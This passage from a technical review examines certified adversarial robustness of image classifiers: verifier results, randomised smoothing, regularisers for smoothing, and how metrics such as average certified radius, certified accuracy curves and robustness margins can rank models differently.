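| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 63 |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 81 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 167 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal entry that runs an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and never splits. It refuted as many tasks as the winner but proved none, though it ran without a graphics processor, so slow hardware may be part of the reason. The networks, images and ε are the same in every row, but the number of proofs ranges from 0 to 127. The gap was smaller on a set of smaller, fully connected networks, where SuperSimple found 21 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 25.

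Longer time limits help, but they still leave some cases undecided. Ladner and colleagues also report a run of α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks with certified training, using 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The run left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided, and those cases alone account for about 35 days of computing.

Undecided inputs can put a comparison in doubt. Two of the six networks classify CIFAR-10 images, with $\varepsilon = 2/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and one is a wider version of the other:

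| Network | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The standard network leads by almost six percentage points. But if every undecided input were stable and correctly classified, the wider network would lead, with 74.61% against 72.62%. If the same share of undecided inputs is stable in both networks, the order reverses once that share passes about three quarters, but the actual share is unknown. The run does establish that the standard network is easier to certify with this tool at this time limit.

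Verifiers also produce errors. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Some such errors are ordinary bugs, and floating-point rounding can cause others. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

These capacity figures come mostly from networks whose training made them easier to verify. The developers of the CIFAR-100 networks used CROWN during training, and the developers of the vision transformers trained them on attacked images. Weight decay and dropout are not designed to make verification easier. Li and colleagues warn that on networks without robust training, verifiers tend either to run for a long time or to return trivial bounds. A study of ordinary regularisers should therefore expect to use smaller networks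 or smaller values of ε than the competition figures suggest, or to leave many more inputs undecided.

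## What does randomised smoothing certify, and can it compare regularisers?

Unlike the deterministic verifiers, randomised smoothing needs only the network's predictions, not its weights. It adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the majority class. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the input can overturn it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the version of this guarantee that most later work uses. It also applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, where no other certified method had been shown to work. The best ImageNet model had a certified accuracy of 49% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5.

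### The radius formula

Let $f(x)$ now stand for the class that the trained network predicts. The smoothed classifier $g$ predicts the class that $f$ returns most often under noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Every pixel receives its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let $p$ be the probability of the most frequent class. If $p$ is above one half, $g$ predicts the same class at every input closer to $x$ in the $\ell_2$ norm than

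$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33, so σ = 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.58. With the same σ, $p = 0.9$ gives 0.32 and $p = 0.6$ gives 0.06.

The proof looks for the worst network that fits the facts. When an attacker moves $x$ by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. All we know about $f$ is that it assigns a share $p$ of the original cloud to class $c$. Among all classifiers with this property, which one loses the most of that share when the cloud moves? An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical test, shows that it is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ. For this classifier the share of class $c$ after the move is

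$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Since this worst case is a possible network, nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone.

For a linear classifier with two classes, $f$ and $g$ are identical and the formula is exact. In the two-pixel model from earlier, the boundary is 0.2 from the input. With σ = 0.25, a share $\Phi(0.2/0.25) = 0.79$ of the noisy copies stays on the correct side, and the formula converts this share back into the distance of 0.2.

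With more than two classes, the probability $p_2$ of the runner-up can improve the result:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big).$$

The simpler formula assumes that the runner-up gets all the probability that the top class does not. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that it therefore cannot certify any radius when $p$ is one half or less, while the two-probability version still can. For example, if the top class has 45% and the runner-up 10%, the two-probability version gives a radius of 0.14 at σ = 0.25.

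### Estimating p by sampling

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower limit for $p$ that holds with probability 99.9%. If the limit is above one half, they put it into the formula, and otherwise they abstain. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.989, and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.57 instead of the 0.58 given by $p$ = 0.99.

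The failure probability α, here 0.001, applies to each input separately, so in a test set of 10,000 images, up to about ten certificates could be wrong on average.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower limit for $p$ is only $\alpha^{1/n}$. With $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, this is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$, however stable the smoothed classifier is. Ten times as many samples would raise the cap only to about $4.4\sigma$.

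Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds with a 110-layer network, and certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds with a 50-layer network. The theorem holds for any classifier $f$, so the number of unstable neurons doesn't affect the proof. This is useful for comparing regularisers, because a network cannot get a larger radius merely by suiting a particular relaxation.

### Whose stability is it?

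The certificate applies to $g$, the majority vote, and not to $f$, the trained network, which can be much less robust. Take a classifier with one input number that predicts class 2 between 0.01 and 0.02 and class 1 everywhere else. At $x = 0$ its critical ε is 0.01. With σ = 0.25, the noisy input falls in the class 2 interval only 1.6% of the time, so $p$ is 0.984 and the certified radius of the smoothed classifier is 0.54. This radius is valid for $g$, because no input gives class 2 a majority, but it is 54 times the critical ε of $f$. The CIFAR-10 networks of Sutton and colleagues, which attacks fooled far more easily than random noise did, may have a similar gap.

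Anyone who wants the guarantee to hold in use must therefore deploy the vote, which takes extra computation. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found that a vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and abstained on 12% of images, and that using 10,000 copies reduced abstentions to 1%. The same problem arises in regression, where Zhang and Frank criticise earlier smoothing methods for guaranteeing that the smoothed output stays near the base model's output, even though the smoothed model is the one in use. The earlier proofs don't hold when the guarantee is moved to the smoothed output, so Zhang and Frank derive a new proof.

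This means that when regularisers are compared, a higher certified radius may come from better tolerance of Gaussian noise. The noise is much larger than the perturbations being certified. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.25 typically has a length of about 14, which is 24 times the radius of 0.58 that might be certified with it. Cohen and colleagues note that there is no particular reason to expect a network trained only on clean images to classify such noisy copies correctly, so they add Gaussian noise to the training images.

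Smoothing networks trained on clean images with weight decay, dropout or a Jacobian penalty would mostly show which of them copes best with unfamiliar noise. Adding noise to every network's training images avoids this problem, but the experiment then compares the regularisers in combination with noise training, and they might rank differently without it. Either way, the ranking is informative for someone who plans to deploy a smoothed classifier, but much less so for someone who will deploy the network alone.

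The experimenter also has to choose σ. A larger σ scales up the radius but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the average radius rises until σ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0, then falls.

### Regularisers for smoothing

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers developed several training methods to enlarge the radii that smoothing certifies. The baseline is Gaussian training, which is ordinary training on images with added Gaussian noise. SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples made by attacking the smoothed classifier. MACER maximises a differentiable stand-in for the certified radius.

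Consistency regularisation is closest to an ordinary penalty. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, start from the observation that if the network gives the same output for every noisy copy, then $p = 1$ and the radius is as large as it can be. Their loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\eta),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\eta),\, \hat F(x)\big) \Big],$$

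where $F$ is the list of class probabilities from the network, $\hat F(x)$ is its average over the noise, $y$ is the true label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The second term penalises predictions that vary from one noisy copy to another. Two copies per image are enough in practice.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the consistency penalty at λ = 20 raised the average certified radius from 0.525 to 0.737, but accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 65.7% to 59.0%. At λ = 10, the radius was 0.725 and the accuracy was 64.8%. Stability training, an older penalty on the difference between the outputs for the clean image and a noisy copy, reached a radius of 0.521. SmoothAdv reached 0.717 after a search over hundreds of models, and took 23 hours to train, compared with 9 for the consistency penalty. Jeong and Shin found that when λ was high enough, networks often had the maximum radius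 on every input while their accuracy fell to chance level.

Two later methods are SmoothMix (2021), which calibrates the confidence of the smoothed classifier, and CAT-RS (2023), which applies different losses to easy and hard images. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compared all of these on CIFAR-10 and added a method of their own. These are some of their results for σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy in per cent at four radii:

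| Training | Average radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

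The ranking depends on the noise level. At σ = 0.5, consistency regularisation has a larger average certified radius than SmoothAdv and MACER. At σ = 1.0, it has the smallest of the three, at 0.757 against 0.790 and 0.760.

The size of the gains depends on the baseline. At σ = 0.25, Jeong and Shin report a rise from 0.424 with Gaussian training to 0.551 with their penalty. Sun and colleagues trained the Gaussian baseline on four noisy copies of each image and obtained 0.486, against 0.547 for the penalty, which roughly halves the gain. They also used the original developers' trained models wherever they could, so the amount of tuning differs between the rows of their table.

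### Average certified radius and its critics

The average certified radius in these comparisons counts a misclassified input as zero:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i) \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = y_i\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of test inputs and the last factor is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. An input on which the procedure abstains also counts as zero. Sun and colleagues surveyed papers on smoothing from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that customised the model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of the ten based the claim on this average alone, without an improvement at every radius.

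Their main objection is that easy inputs dominate the average. The curve $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ becomes very steep as $p$ approaches 1. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one, and raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. A regulariser can therefore raise the average by increasing $p$ on images that the network already classifies well, even if the network gets worse on the others.

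The table is consistent with this. Gaussian training has the smallest average radius but the highest accuracy at radius 0, and the more elaborate methods are more accurate only at larger radii. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly easy and hard images affect the weights at the end of training. The average gradient from easy images was 0.45 times that from hard ones with Gaussian training, and 4.28 times with CAT-RS.

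To test the explanation, they modified Gaussian training to favour easy images. They discarded hard images partway through training, sampled the remaining images with larger radii more often, and searched for noise that would still fool the network on easy ones. This gave the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, and on ImageNet it achieved 85% to 96% of the best earlier methods' gain over Gaussian training.

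Another objection concerns the number of samples. Take two balanced classes and σ = 1. One classifier always answers class 1. Another is right on every input with $p = 0.9$. The average radius ranks them as follows:

| Samples | Constant answer | p = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 samples, the useless classifier stays ahead, and with the usual 100,000 it scores 1.9, compared with less than 1.3. Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can reach any average with enough samples. This matters most when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10, a constant classifier is right for a tenth of the images, so its average at σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples would be about 0.19, far below every row of the earlier table. With ten classes, the dominance of easy inputs is a more serious problem.

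The methods do improve certified accuracy at large radii, as Sun and colleagues accept. At a radius of 1.5, CAT-RS certifies 27.1% of images and Gaussian training 9.4%. CAT-RS is the better choice for someone who needs protection at that radius, but probably not for someone who needs it at 0.1. The average certified radius doesn't show this difference. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, or the whole distribution of $p$ over the test set.

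### Concept bottlenecks

Accuracy and radius gave conflicting results in a comparison by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Interpretable but Fragile?*. They studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict features that a person can name and then derive the class from those features alone. Some earlier researchers had suggested that such a bottleneck acts as a regulariser by filtering out irrelevant detail. The study is related to the comparisons above but differs in kind, because the bottleneck changes a trained network rather than adding a penalty during training.

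They took a standard 50-layer network and a bottleneck version with the same pretrained backbone, and smoothed both. The images came from a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture of a bird. The noise went into the latent vector, so the radii are distances between latent vectors and don't translate into pixel changes. Each average covers five random sets of 200 images, with 1,000 noisy copies per image:

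| σ | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, bottleneck | Radius, standard | Radius, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 0.0228 | 0.0215 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 0.0747 | 0.0672 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.1034 | 0.0918 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 57.1% | 0.1263 | 0.1183 |

At the lowest noise level, the bottleneck model is more accurate than the standard network but has the smaller radius. At the other levels, the standard network is more accurate and has the larger radius.

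Part of the disagreement could arise because the radius is averaged only over inputs that the smoothed model classifies correctly without abstaining. A model that gets a few more borderline inputs right lowers its average by adding small radii. But even if the extra 1.2% of inputs all had a radius of zero, they would account for only about a fifth of the difference. The standard network still has the larger average, about 0.0219 against 0.0209, when failures count as zero, as they do in the formula for the average certified radius.

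The study kept only images on which the two original networks agreed, and took their shared answer as the correct label. Its accuracy figures measure agreement with that answer, so a wrong answer that both networks share counts as correct.

A second kind of noise flips named features at random before the generator draws the picture, and the radius is then the number of flips guaranteed not to change the prediction. On one task with 15 classes of everyday objects and animals, more flipping lowered the standard network's accuracy from 94.4% to 86.0% and raised its average radius from 0.86 to 2.48 flips, even though the network itself stayed the same.

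On an easier ten-class task, both models were 100% accurate under latent noise and had average radii of about 2.46σ at every noise level. That is almost exactly the largest radius that can be certified with 1,000 samples at a failure probability of 0.001, so the tie doesn't show which model is more stable.

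## Which number should summarise a model's certified stability?

Certifying a test set gives one radius per input, so a researcher who wants to rank regularisers has to summarise these radii. Different summaries can rank the same two models differently, even if we know every critical ε exactly. For example, two models, A and B, both classify five test inputs correctly. Model A has a critical ε of 0.01 on four of them and 0.20 on the fifth, while model B has 0.04 on all five.

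| Summary | Model A | Model B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy at ε = 0.03 | 20% | 100% | B |
| Certified accuracy at ε = 0.05 | 20% | 0% | A |
| Mean critical ε | 0.048 | 0.040 | A |
| Median critical ε | 0.01 | 0.04 | B |

If perturbations never exceed 0.01, the two models are equally good. B is better for perturbations between 0.01 and 0.04. Above 0.04, A is better, though it protects only one input in five.

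### Certified accuracy at one ε and at every ε

Let $r_i$ be the certified radius at test input $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the model classifies that input correctly and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy at ε is

$$\text{CA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_i \ge \varepsilon].$$

The fraction of inputs with a certified radius of at least ε is useful to anyone who knows how large the perturbations will be, but it doesn't show how far each input is from the threshold. An input with a radius just below ε counts the same as one with a radius of zero, and an input that barely passes counts the same as one with a radius of 10ε.

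Plotting CA(ε) against ε gives the certified accuracy curve. It starts at or below the ordinary accuracy and can only fall. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed curves of this kind to separate the analysis of robustness from the choice of a threshold. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then applied them to published networks. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, as the percentage of test images that survive an attack:

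| Training | ε = 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| On attacked images | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Certified training | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Margin penalty and attacked images | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Margin penalty for two norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

The margin penalties are regularisers that push decision boundaries away from the training points. Training on attacked images is the best method at the smallest perturbation size ε, but the worst of the four robust methods at the largest. These figures come from attacks, but certified curves can also cross as ε increases.

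Two curves can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of thresholds with none in common, there is a data set and a pair of classifiers for which the first classifier does better at every threshold on one list and worse at every threshold on the other. Their construction puts all the data on a line, with class 0 on the left, class 1 on the right and a wide gap between them. One classifier has its boundary at the left edge of the gap and the other at the right edge. At the listed thresholds, only class 0 points are close enough to the first classifier's boundary to affect its curve, and only class 1 points are close enough to the second's. One can therefore shape the two curves independently by choosing where to place the points of each class.

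Changing the norm can also make crossings appear or disappear. Risse and colleagues compared two networks, one trained with a margin penalty for the $\ell_2$ norm and the other with a penalty covering several norms. The first was more robust in the $\ell_\infty$ norm at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, but the second was more robust in the $\ell_2$ norm at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Both thresholds are typical of the literature.

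Papers often report results for only one threshold, ε. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 gave results for a single ε and five covered a wide range. Three of those five concerned randomised smoothing, which produces a radius for each input anyway.

### The mean

The mean critical ε, which some papers call the average minimum distortion, does not require choosing a threshold. If misclassified inputs count as zero, as they do in the average certified radius for smoothing, the mean certified radius equals the area under the certified accuracy curve, $\int_0^\infty \text{CA}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$.

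For model A, the curve is at 100% up to 0.01 and at 20% from there to 0.20, so the area is $0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.19 = 0.048$. Most of this area comes from values of ε where A fails on four of the five inputs. Without the fifth input, the mean would drop to 0.01. A few very stable inputs can therefore raise the mean substantially even when most inputs are fragile.

### The robustness distribution

A robustness distribution keeps all the critical ε values and shows what share of inputs has a critical value below each ε. For correctly classified inputs, it carries the same information as the curve, turned upside down. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues computed it for 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training, using 100 training images and 100 test images. They searched a grid of 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399 with a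 complete verifier and a limit of one hour per run. They ran two values of ε in parallel and cancelled one whenever the other's result settled it. Each input took about 12 runs and two hours on average.

Two of these networks show the same kind of reversal as the five-input example. A network called net had a better worst case than one called relu_4_1024 but was more fragile on typical inputs. On training images, net was stable for 100% of correctly classified inputs at $\varepsilon = 0.012$, compared with 93% for relu_4_1024. At $\varepsilon = 0.04$, net was stable for 49% and relu_4_1024 for 66%.

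The distribution still leaves out which inputs are fragile, so two regularisers could produce identical distributions while protecting different images. Bosman and colleagues compared the critical ε of each test image across networks and found an average rank correlation of 0.39. For the networks net and relu_4_1024 it was 0.13, so an image's fragility for one is a weak predictor of its fragility for the other.

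For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the critical ε values are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. If they are, two numbers describe the whole distribution. But a test on about 100 inputs can easily miss a moderate departure from that shape, and when Bosman and colleagues used 400 images for some of the networks, the test rejected it. They blame the test, which they consider unreliable for large samples of values from a grid. The log-normal shape is probably best treated as an approximation. Most of the networks that they trained on attacked images did not have it, so a regulariser might change the shape of the distribution as well as its scale.

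### The robustness margin

Kielhöfer and colleagues condense the distribution into a low quantile, which they call the robustness margin. (This is unrelated to the margin between class scores.) For a tolerated failure rate σ, it is the ε below which a share σ of the critical values lies:

$$P(\varepsilon^* < \varepsilon_\sigma) = \sigma,$$

where $\varepsilon^*$ is the critical ε of a random correctly classified input. With σ = 0.05, the model is stable at $\varepsilon_\sigma$ for 95% of such inputs. In the five-input example, this is simply the smallest value, 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B.

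The user still has to choose a number, but it is an acceptable failure rate, σ, instead of an acceptable perturbation, ε. Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that the failure rate is the more familiar quantity in most fields. That seems right for quality control, but less so for someone who knows the size of the perturbations and wants to find the failure rate. The robustness margin also ignores everything above the quantile, so it may not change when a regulariser makes the most stable 95% of inputs twice as stable.

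They tested two ways of estimating it. The non-parametric estimate sorts the critical values and picks two of them as the ends of a confidence interval. With 100 inputs, σ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, these are the second and the eleventh smallest values, so the other 89 inputs matter only by being larger. The parametric estimate assumes a log-normal distribution. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation $s$ of the logarithms, from which the quantile follows as

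$$\varepsilon_{0.05} \approx e^{\mu - 1.645\,s}.$$

Every input contributes to this estimate, so it needs fewer of them.

The test used critical values for up to 1,000 images on each of three MNIST networks. Kielhöfer and colleagues drew samples of 10 to 850 values, 1,000 for each size, and checked whether two networks' intervals separated in the right order. The parametric estimate needed about 100 inputs to identify the more robust network reliably, and the non-parametric one at least 200. With fewer, both usually gave overlapping intervals, which is safer than a wrong ranking. Below 20 inputs, however, the non-parametric estimate often gave separate intervals for two equally robust networks. It is unreliable for small samples because, with 20 inputs, there is a 36% chance that all the values lie above the true 5% quantile, and then even the smallest is too high to serve as a lower limit.

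These sample sizes come from three pairs of networks, one of which was a tie. Distinguishing regularisers that differ less would take more inputs. The intervals also account only for the choice of test images, not for variation between training seeds. The parametric estimate did pass a fairly hard test, though, because one of the three networks was net_256x4, the only one of the original 12 for which Bosman and colleagues had rejected the log-normal shape.

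The same networks show how much the choice of summary matters. On test images, Bosman and colleagues report a mean critical ε of 0.038 for net, 0.067 for net_256x4 and 0.068 for relu_4_1024. By the robustness margin at σ = 0.05, Kielhöfer and colleagues found that net and relu_4_1024 were tied and that both were ahead of net_256x4. So the mean puts net far behind net_256x4, and the robustness margin puts it in front. (The two studies used different numbers of images, but a gap in the means of almost a factor of two is unlikely to come from that.)

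### Misclassified and undecided inputs

Suppose that two models, C and D, have these results on 100 test inputs at one ε:

| Model | Misclassified | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 66 | 12 | 20 |
| D | 20 | 62 | 18 | 0 |

The order of the two models depends on which inputs enter the calculation:

| Scoring | C | D | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, undecided counts as failure | 66% | 62% | C |
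| Correctly classified only, undecided counts as failure | 67% | 78% | D |
| Correctly classified only, undecided left out | 85% | 78% | C |

Certified accuracy counts a misclassified input as a failure. Bosman et al. and Kielhöfer et al. exclude misclassified inputs, which separates stability from accuracy but scores each model on a different set of images. A less accurate model is then scored on easier images, because it tends to misclassify the hard ones.

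Leaving misclassified images out of the mean can have a large effect. Bosman and colleagues trained the relu_4_1024 architecture once on images from a single-step attack and once on images from a multi-step attack. The mean critical ε on correctly classified test images was 0.223 for the first network and 30% higher, at 0.290, for the second. But the first network classified all 100 test images correctly, and the second only 77. If misclassified images count as zero, both means are 0.223.

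Undecided inputs raise a similar problem. When the verifier cannot settle some values of ε, Bosman and colleagues record the largest ε below them that it proved. For the 12 ordinary MNIST networks, this affected only 2.6% of inputs. It was far more common for the larger networks that they trained on German traffic signs. One architecture gave these results on test images:

| Training | Inputs affected | Mean proved ε | Mean smallest refuted ε |
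|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Many-step attacks | 85% | 0.015 | 0.044 |

By the proved values, training on attacked images doubles the stability. But the true means lie between the two columns, and these ranges overlap slightly. Results for some CIFAR-10 networks were even less conclusive. For one network, the verifier could not settle any value of ε on 30% of test images after ordinary training and on 62% after training with many-step attacks. Leaving those images out would base the comparison only on inputs that were easy to verify, and Bosman and colleagues dropped the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis.

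Counting both misclassified and undecided inputs as failures is the safest convention, because the true score can't be lower, however the undecided inputs are resolved. The score should be reported with the shares of misclassified and undecided inputs, so that readers can work out the other scores. If one model still scores higher when all of its undecided inputs count as failures and all of the other model's count as stable, resolving those inputs can't change the ranking.

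### How to choose ε

The usual perturbation sizes in the $\ell_\infty$ norm are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues found no stated reasons for these values. The best reason for choosing a size would come from the application, such as a sensor's known error, but image benchmarks have no application.

A useful ε has to separate the models. If it is too small, certified accuracy is close to ordinary accuracy for every model, and if it is too large, every model scores zero. The usual values for CIFAR-10 suit robustly trained networks. In Risse and colleagues' comparison, the network with ordinary training kept only 1% accuracy under attack at 4/255, and its certified accuracy can be no higher. A study of weight decay and dropout at that threshold would therefore probably find certified accuracy near zero for most models.

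The data set puts an upper limit on ε. If two images of different classes are a distance $D$ apart, their ε-balls overlap once ε reaches $D/2$, and no model can then classify both images correctly and be ε-stable at both. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest such distance in the $\ell_\infty$ norm as 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs, so the limits are 0.44, about 0.135 and 0.035. An ε of 0.3 is therefore possible for MNIST but far above the limit for the traffic signs, where even 8/255, or 0.031, is only just within it.

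Robust training complicates the choice because it usually has its own ε. Risse and colleagues examined networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, and found that the robustness curve changes slope at roughly the ε used in training. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries only just past that threshold. Testing at the same ε would then overstate the method's robustness.

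When comparing regularisers, it makes sense to fix several values of ε before seeing any results and to publish the whole curve, because anyone who picks one ε afterwards can often choose which regulariser wins.

### When the proper label is in doubt

All of these summaries assume that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball, which can be false at a large ε. Suppose a change within ε turns a handwritten 3 into something people read as a 5. A classifier that switches its prediction to 5 is not ε-stable, so the image lowers its score, while a classifier that still predicts 3 may be certified even though that prediction is wrong for the changed image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls changed images that still get the old label invariance-based adversarial examples.

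Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced them for MNIST. Their program took a test digit, found the closest training image of another class after small shifts and rotations, and altered the digit towards it within the $\ell_\infty$ ball. They also made some by hand. A change counted as successful if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new label:

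| ε | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tried the altered images on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The network agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates were valid, but the answer they guaranteed was often no longer right. Both values of ε are below the limit of 0.44 derived from the distances between MNIST images. That limit is too high because an altered digit can look like a 5 without coming close to any 5 in the data set.

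A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always agrees with the labels is as hard as the classification task itself, because with such a measure one could classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

The problem extends beyond MNIST. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) had three people and the language model GPT-4 judge 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images. It classed 727 as invalid because the original object had become imperceptible or the image now seemed to show something else. On this evidence, 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target for CIFAR-10, and the study puts the realistic limit at about 90%.

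At small ε, counterexamples with a defensible new label have only a minor effect on certified figures. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues manually checked counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found for an MNIST network at $\varepsilon = 0.03$. They judged the network's new label defensible in 79 of 695 cases, or 11%. (They give the rate as 12.9%, which does not match their counts.) For a CIFAR-10 network at the same ε, they judged it defensible in 35 of 615 cases, or 6%.

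A repeat of the MNIST run used a looser rule, which also let the network give an image a second label if several of nine other classifiers had given that label to the original image. The number of proofs rose only from 294 to 307, out of 993 images. For most of the doubtful cases, the verifier must have found another counterexample that broke even the looser rule.

Doubtful labels are therefore unlikely to determine the result of a comparison between ordinary regularisers on MNIST, where the mean critical ε in Bosman and colleagues' networks was between 0.03 and 0.07. They matter much more at ε = 0.3 or 0.4, where a regulariser can raise certified accuracy by making the network ignore real differences between digits.

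## What do certificates show about weight decay, dropout and sensitivity penalties?

The certified radius at an input grows with the margin and shrinks as the scores become more sensitive to the input. A regulariser can change both the margin and the sensitivity. If it lowers them in the same proportion, the radius stays the same. Smaller weights or a smaller Lipschitz constant therefore do not by themselves show that a model has become more stable.

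### Shrinking every weight

Take the two-pixel classifier from earlier, with scores $6x_1$ and $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and the input $(0.8,\ 0.35)$, and halve every weight:

| | Original weights | Halved weights |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 0.5 |
| Steepest slope of the lead ($\ell_2$) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Lipschitz constant of the scores | 7.02 | 3.51 |
| Critical ε ($\ell_2$) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Halving both scores at every input doesn't change which is larger, so the critical ε stays the same. The same is true of a ReLU network without biases. Halving all the weights in four layers divides every score by 16, along with the Lipschitz constant and the bounds from IBP or linear relaxation.

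Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, give a related example from a trained network. When they applied softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, to the network's output, the estimated Lipschitz constant fell sharply. The critical ε did not change, because softmax keeps the classes in the same order.

Weight decay can still increase the radius by changing the weights relative to each other. Suppose that a class 1 image has the value 1 in both pixels, and that the lead of class 1 is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Here are two choices of weights:

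| Weights | Sum of squares | Lead | $\ell_2$ radius | $\ell_\infty$ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

The cross-entropy loss on this image is the same for both, because it depends only on the lead. Weight decay favours the second choice, which spreads the evidence over two pixels and so increases the $\ell_2$ radius by 41%. The $\ell_\infty$ radius doesn't improve, because an attacker can move both pixels at once. Weight decay is known to push the boundary of linear classifiers away from the training points. Hoffman and colleagues say it remains unclear whether this also happens in deep networks.

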